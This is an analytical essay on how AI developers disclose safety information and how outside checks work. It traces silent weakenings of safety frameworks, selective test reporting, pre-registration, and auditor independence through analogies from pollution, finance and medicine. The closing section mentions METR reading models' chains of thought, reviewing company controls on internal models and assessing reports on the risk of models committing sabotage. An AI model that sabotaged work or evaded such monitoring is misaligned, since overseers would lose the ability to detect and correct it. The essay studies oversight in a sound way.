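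The best practice Zhu found was the redline, a marked-up copy of the framework showing every insertion and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries left out one and described another only vaguely. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a promise. Zhu's headline rates exclude the redlined revisions, which makes Anthropic's overall record look worse than it is.

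Some changes are harder to spot because the company replaces the file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only corrected typing errors or links, but Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

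Of 306 material changes that companies made to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the company described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

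The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these are included, weakenings were just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one way and looser in another, and excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%. A weaker commitment can also be sensible. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort, or after six months of accumulated improvements. It replaced this rule with risk reports every three to six months, which some readers might prefer.

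Zhu's most troubling finding, though also one of the less certain, is that companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the rates were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, and the statistical test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision usually are not. Still, the gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but in one of them it was only two percentage points.

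The coding is another weakness. Zhu used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, for the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. No one else coded the documents independently. When Zhu repeated the first pass three times and re-examined every disputed row, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

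Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but much less often on whether an announcement was full or partial. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that second distinction. The evidence is therefore fairly good that companies leave many changes unmentioned, but only suggestive that they disclose weakenings less fully than strengthenings.

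Even a clear gap would not prove that anyone meant to hide something. Changelog writers may remember the new policy they worked on and overlook the sentences it replaced. Zhu considers a less innocent explanation from the sociology of organisations, that companies keep up a formal display for outsiders and talk more about what they add to it than what they loosen. But Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that changelog writers may simply champion the new measures. Internal drafts and emails could settle the question, but outsiders do not have them.

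SB 53 has not yet made a visible difference. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before it took effect and 67% for the five after, but there are too few revisions to support a conclusion about the law. The law leaves room for silent changes because developers must justify a material modification but need not list what changed. The EU Code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but a few general lines could satisfy that. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which would take little work for a company that already knows what it changed.

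### What companies wrote when the law required it

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, looked at the first responses.

OpenAI posted a short document listing four kinds of data: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (computer-generated text or images). This description would fit almost any large chatbot. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI products, from advertising tools to YouTube. The law requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material, and Google wrote that it "may". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. But Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three disclosures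 was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

The legislature shares the blame for the vagueness. An early draft of AB 2013 asked for "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators changed this to a high-level summary and let developers give the amount of data as a general range. A company that posts a page of generalities may have done roughly what the law asks, so vague disclosures under it are better evidence of weak drafting than of evasion by companies.

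Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can make a disclosure law ineffective. The first is the specification gap between the law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book needs a way to search the training data. Under AB 2013, she learns only whether the data includes any copyrighted works, which is true of nearly every large model.

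AB 2013's requirements are hard to enforce, partly because the law does not assign an agency to enforce them. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to fall under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while a frank disclosure could invite a far more expensive copyright lawsuit. False answers would also be hard to catch, because a model can learn from a book without reproducing it. US food labels had a similar problem. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products had labels with incorrect vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped checking labels this way.

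Accurate and well-enforced disclosures may still change nothing, a problem that Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most people cannot understand a long technical document. Those who can may have no better product to switch to, since every leading model may have been trained on copyrighted text. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and campaign groups, who can interpret them for everyone else.

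Safety reports could have the same problems. For example, reporting a test score without the number of attempts leaves a specification gap. SB 53 should have a smaller enforcement gap than AB 2013 because it carries fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's version of the training-data duty is stricter. Companies must summarise their training data in an official template, and the Commission can fine those that do not. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks for these summaries. By 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began, an exhaustive search had found only five summaries to assess. The major developers had published none, although many had released updated models.

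By 7 August, a few days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, the same research group had found 39 summaries. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most earned a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The template asks companies which websites their software collected text from, but no company named them. Many companies listed Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date.

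Upcoming enforcement probably pushed companies to publish summaries, but it did not make the summaries specific. The grades reflect AI Accountability Lab's own view that the summaries should help people such as copyright holders assert their rights. The count of 20 missing summaries is also preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one summary might be enough if Sol was built on Luna.

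### Safety reports under the new laws

Companies' disclosures about training data are only a rough guide to how they will report on safety, because a detailed list of data sources can help somebody sue the company, whereas a thorough safety test may reassure customers. Outside criticism of the new safety reports has so far mostly concerned particular releases. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control.

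Researchers who want to grade the reports more widely face two obstacles. They may never see the EU's confidential model reports, and California has not yet settled how detailed frameworks must be. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53.

The public sees least about the models that companies use internally, because the regular summaries of those risks are confidential. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further than the law required by voluntarily giving METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models. Such access lets an outside team examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), METR's report was the first to assess the risks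 of internal use across several companies.

The same paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because a published framework creates a written record that regulators can use if safety claims later prove false or incomplete. This is a stronger reason to avoid outright lies than to avoid vague promises, which are hard to break. The record also helps only if someone compares old versions with new ones. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because it already receives every signatory's framework updates, and Zhu points out that it could calculate each signatory's silent revision rate.

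## Why does a duty to disclose not bring out bad news by itself?

In theory, companies should reveal nearly all their bad news even without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now known as unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. Customers see only the scores that developers publish. If nobody published, customers would assume that every model had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then work out that the remaining developers score between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Every developer above 25 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the assumed score for the rest to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with the lowest possible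 score had no reason to publish.

Because developers choose most of the tests in a model report, much of its content is still voluntary, and the unravelling argument is a reason to hope that bad results would come out anyway. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Readers know that the developer has a result.
- The developer cannot misstate the result, and readers understand it.
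- Readers notice when a result is missing and assume the worst.
- The evidence is fixed, so the developer cannot keep testing until it gets a result it likes.

### Why developers can stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies may withhold results that aren't terrible if disclosure itself harms them. In the example above, suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would. If every developer scoring below 20 stays silent, customers assume a score of 10 for all of them. A developer with a score of 15 then does better by staying silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 5. Customers cannot tell whether a silent developer has a terrible result or just one that wasn't worth publishing.

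AI developers have real reasons to withhold detailed test results, which can help rivals or attackers. The state laws allow redactions for these reasons, so readers can't safely assume the worst about a blacked-out paragraph.

Ronald Dye considered a different problem in 1985, when readers do not know whether the firm has any information to disclose. Suppose one developer in ten never ran the safety test, and customers cannot tell which one. Silent developers now include some innocent ones, with an average score of 50, as well as those hiding a score below some level v. Customers' assumption about a silent developer must equal the average for the whole silent group:

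v = [0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (v/100) × (v/2)] ÷ [0.1 + 0.9 × (v/100)]

The solution is about 24, so developers scoring below that, roughly the worst quarter of the range, can hide among the few that never tested. If half of the developers had not tested, those scoring below about 41 could hide.

Dye's problem closely fits AI safety tests because the state laws cover only assessments that the developer carried out. If a report does not mention whether a model can help someone make nerve agents, the developer may have found something alarming or may never have tested for it. Tight release schedules make the second explanation believable, and a developer cannot easily prove that it did not run a test.

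The assumptions about readers are also doubtful. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A wary buyer can ask for the same chart for the other furnaces. But someone reading a model report that lists eight tests may not know there was a ninth. Regulators have a similar difficulty. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to rely on public signals such as test scores and incident reports.

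Even readers who know that somebody selected the evidence may not fully account for the selection. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment where some participants chose which evidence to show others. Showing only favorable evidence often distorted the message more than concealing evidence altogether did, and some recipients partly ignored the fact that the evidence had been selected.

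### A pass from an unknown number of tests

Developers can also go on testing in private. Suppose a safe model passes a certain safety test 90% of the time. The test is noisy, so an unsafe model passes 20% of the time. Before seeing any results, readers think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the developer runs the test once and reports a pass, the probability that the model is safe is:

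0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

Now suppose the developer can run the test up to five times, stops at the first pass and reports only that pass. An unsafe model fails all five tests with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it gets a pass to report 67% of the time. A safe model almost always gets one, since it fails all five only once in 100,000 series. The probability that the model is safe is now:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 60%

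The published result is the same in both cases. With more private tests, it becomes almost worthless:

| Tests the developer could run | Chance that an unsafe model gets a pass | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

A safety report therefore has to disclose how many tests the developer ran. If readers learn that the model failed once and then passed, they should put the chance that it is safe at only 36%, because an unsafe model is more likely to produce that sequence (0.8 × 0.2) than a safe one (0.1 × 0.9). Full disclosure can also help a developer with a safe model. If the model passes four of five planned tests, the chance that it is safe is about 98%, so a report that includes a failure can be much more reassuring than one that shows a single pass.

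These figures assume independent runs, and repeating exactly the same test would usually help an unsafe model less. But a developer can also vary the prompts, the tools or the version of the model, much as companies did on Chatbot Arena when they entered many private variants and published one score. Dave and colleagues assume, but did not measure, similar reporting behaviour in their simulation of the AI market, where retesting a model can raise its published score but never lower it.

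Sceptical readers could in principle correct for hidden tests. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, models a sender that wants a particular conclusion and does research that readers cannot observe. Readers work out how much research the sender would have found worthwhile, and treat any missing results as bad ones. The sender therefore has to do more research than it would if readers could watch, and then discloses all of it to prove its honesty. When the extra research is good for society, a disclosure mandate could do harm. Henry also finds cases where the sender withholds evidence, which makes a mandate more attractive.

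AI safety testing looks closer to the cases where evidence stays hidden. To correct for missing results, readers would need a fair idea of how many tests a developer was likely to run, but outsiders rarely know what a test costs the developer or how many versions the developer tried.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company and a regulator that has a higher safety standard and can withdraw the company's product. The regulator is initially inclined to keep the product on the market. If the two standards are fairly close, the company learns just as much whether or not the regulator can see its tests. Secrecy then leaves the regulator worse off, because the company can hide results that would have led to a withdrawal. If the standards are far apart, secrecy can benefit both sides, since making every test visible may discourage the company from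 testing.

### The greenhouse gas registry

In 1992, the U.S. Congress authorized a program that let companies put their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions on record. The program gave companies wide freedom to choose which good news to report. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (1994), a company could report the cuts from a single project without giving its total emissions. It could also choose whether to measure those cuts against an average of past years, the highest or lowest of those years, or an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

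Suppose a power company opens a new plant that emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and upgrades an old one to save 200,000 tonnes. It could truthfully report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes even though its total emissions had risen by 800,000. The program's checks would not have caught this. According to GAO's *Department of Energy*, a review by Congress's auditors, the program checked reports for arithmetic and internal consistency, while companies assessed and certified the accuracy of their own reports.

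*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compares the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the utilities in the reporting program increased their emissions over time while reporting reductions, whereas those that stayed out decreased theirs. Participation had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output).

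Grist reports that an earlier version of the research covered eight years and used fuel data that the utilities had to file with a different federal agency. Of 550 reports to the registry, 323 (59%) coincided with an actual increase in emissions.

The projects may still have been real. The participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and growing demand for electricity could have outweighed real savings. But a reader of the registry would have been wrong about whether total emissions were rising or falling. Lyon told Norris in *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed* that a company "will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff" unless somebody forces it to tell the whole truth. Companies under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join the program, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that these groups saw it as greenwash.

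The U.S. Department of Energy later tried to fix this with its *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). The guidelines described the old rules, under which 417 organizations had reported by the 2004 reporting year, as "intentionally flexible" to encourage participation. Under the new rules, a large emitter could still report individual projects, but the government would register its reductions only if it supplied data for the whole organization. Some commenters wanted both kinds of report to get the same recognition. The department refused because large emitters would then have had much less reason to do the more expensive reporting for the whole organization.

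For an AI developer, the equivalent of whole-company emissions is a complete list of the tests it ran, with the results. Selective reporting is harder to expose in AI, however. Kim and Lyon could expose it among utilities because the utilities had to disclose their fuel use elsewhere, but no comparable mandatory data exists for dangerous capabilities.

### Declaring the test in advance

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A drug trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on each of 12 independent measures, it will appear to help on at least one of them about 46% of the time. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can then present this chance result as the finding. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers record their tests and how they will judge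 them before they know the results.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication. All of the later ones had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers had to declare their main and secondary outcomes.

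| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Kaplan and Irvin argue that the success rate might have looked much the same as before if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial.

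They also considered other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry had helped fund or donated medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make favorable results more likely.

But Kaplan and Irvin accept that a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials cannot show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve on it. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

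Timing is another reason to doubt the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had registered before publication, which could be years after it began. Their list shows that 12 of the 25 later trials started before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so the researchers could not have registered them there at the outset. None of those 12 found a benefit. The researchers may still have declared the main outcome before they saw the data, but the institute's closer supervision could also account for the results. The positive results on secondary outcomes are good evidence that the choice of outcome matters a great deal, but the evidence that registration produced the whole fall is much weaker.

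Pre-registration also needs readers who check the plan. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a blog post, describes how a reader compared a published experiment on honesty pledges with its pre-registration. The reader objected that one statistical test included a control group with no opportunity to cheat. A positive result therefore mainly showed that some people cheat when they get the chance, and gave little information about the pledges.

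Pre-registration also doesn't remove the reasons for gaming a result. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that pre-registration makes selective analysis somewhat harder but argues that it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, argues from a theoretical model that requiring pre-registration can discourage selective analysis but lead some researchers to fake studies instead, which is worse.

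### What a register of AI tests would record

An AI developer usually hopes for the opposite result from a drug company, because it wants its tests to find no dangerous effect. A register should therefore bring out more worrying results. Before each test, the developer would need to record:

- the name and version of the test, the number of tasks and the risk it addresses;
- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards will be on;
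- the planned elicitation, including attempts, tools, computing budget and any further training;
- the scoring method, any human comparison, and the result that would cross a capability threshold;
- the point at which testing will stop.

Afterwards the developer would add the result of every registered test, including any it abandoned. It would also give dated explanations of changes to the plan and record which version of the model it released. An outside body would have to hold and date the entries so that the developer couldn't write the plan after seeing the score. If the body numbered the entries, readers could see that a result was missing. The body could keep dangerous details confidential and still publish the fact that a test had taken place.

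Existing reporting tools do not fill this role. The framework behind Evaluation Cards, which Ghosh and colleagues based on a review of 52 papers, covers advance plans and pilot runs. But their platform leaves those two items to separate pre-registration systems and collects only what is likely to appear in published documents, so a test that the developer never mentioned would not show up.

A developer could still run informal tests first and register only those it expected the model to pass. How much it gains depends on why the model passed. Suppose the unsafe model that passes 20% of the time gets one lucky pass in five private runs of a test. It still has only a 20% chance of passing the registered run, so the private runs gain the developer nothing. But suppose the developer privately tries five different tests and finds one that the model passes every time, perhaps because it allows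 no tools. The model will pass again in the registered run, and readers who see that pass are back at about 60%.

Banning informal tests would be a mistake, because finding out what a model can do depends partly on trial and error, which testers can't fully plan. It would be better to let them explore freely but require them to log the runs, label them as exploratory, and report how many there were and the most worrying result. If a model breaks into a practice network during an informal test, that is evidence of what it can do, even if nobody planned the test.

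A dishonest developer could leave runs out of the log, but that would be falsifying a record. This is riskier than choosing what to publish, because an employee could report the omission or an inspector could compare the log with the company's computing records.

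## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor could repeat some of a developer's tests or compare the developer's test log with its computing records. But an auditor that depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In a two-year experiment, they worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change the way about half of the factories got their auditors. They then sent independent teams to measure the pollution again.

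### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory picked and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send its report to the factory and the regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. The regulator also punished polluters, cutting off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

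A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

### What the experiment changed

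The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared to need this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
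- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later. These second measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

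To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. For biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, the back-checks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 for a plant that was really at 191 would have a gap of (28 − 191) ÷ 203, or about −0.8. The bonus depended on an average of these gaps, so reporting one pollutant too high could partly offset reporting another too low.

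Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen, so that the researchers could measure how honest those auditors were. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

### What the auditors reported and how the plants responded

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
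|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, while the back-checks did not. If plants had been carefully keeping their pollution just under the limit, both sets of readings would have clustered there.

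The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average understatement by nearly 70%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the reforms had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the reformed system, which is strong evidence that the terms of the job changed how auditors behaved. Comparing these firms' readings directly with back-checks gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was less certain because there were far fewer matched readings.

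The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. Air pollution also fell, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment from an honest report. The regulator responded with a closure warning or disconnection more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times over the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times over.

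The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm done by pollution.

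### What each change contributed

The plants in the reformed system got all of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. There were too few plants to test the changes separately.

Of the individual reforms, paying auditors a bonus for accuracy has the best evidence. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Plants under the old system had no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed for the reformed plants at the new year could have caused the jump.

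The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at old-system plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. The researchers found no similar effect at the reformed plants, where auditors had expected back-checks from the beginning.

The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee, skip the work and perhaps accept a side payment from the plant. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business. The results do suggest that extra income alone did not make auditors more honest, because audit firms working under both systems had that income throughout but reported more honestly only at the reformed plants.

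### What happens when only the payer changes

The American bond market offers a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging the investors who read its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same switch in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

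While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, among corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as on bonds likely to bring it higher fees.

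The effect is modest, and higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but defaulted just as often. Investors also demanded a discount on these firms' bonds, as if they had noticed that the ratings were generous. Mählmann suggests that firms may learn over time how to game the agency.

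Having investors pay for ratings can introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which participants acting as raters leaned towards the position of the investor who was paying them. They leaned less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

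The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated every one too generously. A safety evaluator might likewise rank five models correctly while placing all five below a capability threshold that two had crossed.

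### What happens when only the supervision changes

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Its record helps show whether supervision can improve audits when the client pays.

Almost every auditor of a listed American company is subject to inspection, so researchers have no natural comparison group within the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Their audits must also meet American rules, but some governments barred PCAOB inspectors from their countries. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported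 serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

Inspecting an auditor may also improve its audits of other clients. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. These companies' audits improved after the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, first inspected their auditor.

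DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared American audit firms that inspectors had criticised to different degrees. They looked at audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an "adverse opinion". Audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors found faults in a larger share of their audits. If an audit firm moved from the 10th to the 90th percentile for this share, the chance that a given client would receive an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%.

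The extra adverse opinions went to companies that had in fact misstated their accounts, which suggests that auditors had not simply become more cautious and failed more clients to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose, as they would if auditors were doing more work, but the rise was statistically significant only among the larger audit firms that the board inspects every year.

Earlier research, however, had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits, according to the published version of the same paper, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). One reason may be that inspectors do not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find might not improve the rest of a firm's work.

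Passing an inspection can make auditors less careful. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes research by Daniel Aobdia, who had access to the board's confidential data. After inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, and senior partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client was less likely to have to correct its accounts. But 72% of inspected audits passed, and the quality of those audits fell the following year. Aobdia still thinks the overall effect is positive and suggests that random inspections could keep auditors from relaxing after a pass.

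The inspectors need to be independent as well. PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a drop that large would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. The firms had already been improving, but that trend would have lowered the rate only to 14–17%. Between the two sets of reports, the government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. According to the post, the new board or its parent agency may have removed findings that staff had proposed, but this is speculation because the law keeps that part of the process secret.

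Supervision can therefore improve audits even when the client pays, at least when inspectors find faults and firms have reason to care. This makes it harder to attribute the Gujarat results to independent payment alone, since the back-checks may explain much of the effect.

### How outside evaluators of AI models work now

METR, the nonprofit that assessed several companies' internal models in 2026, depends less on its subjects for money than Gujarat's auditors did. It is funded by donations and, according to its donation page, does not accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to disclosing any conflict it cannot remove. However, the companies give it free model access and tokens, which are valuable because thorough tests use so much computing.

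Access has improved since METR's early work, when it was part of an organisation called ARC. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's assessment of GPT-4, which concluded that to judge the launched model reliably, evaluators would need to test the final version and do further training themselves. METR described its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI in that period as informal. The companies provided some non-public access and computing credits but made no formal commitment to continue.

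In the first Frontier Risk Report (2026), METR assessed four companies' internal models. It could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and review non-public evidence about the companies' controls. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public evidence the public version could include. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but a company could withhold the evidence that best supported an unwelcome one. Readers would then have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

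Other assignments have been narrower. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The same month, it summarized its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and how OpenAI followed up on them. Such reviews can catch bad reasoning or weak methods, but they are closer to inspecting an auditor's paperwork than to measuring the pollution again.

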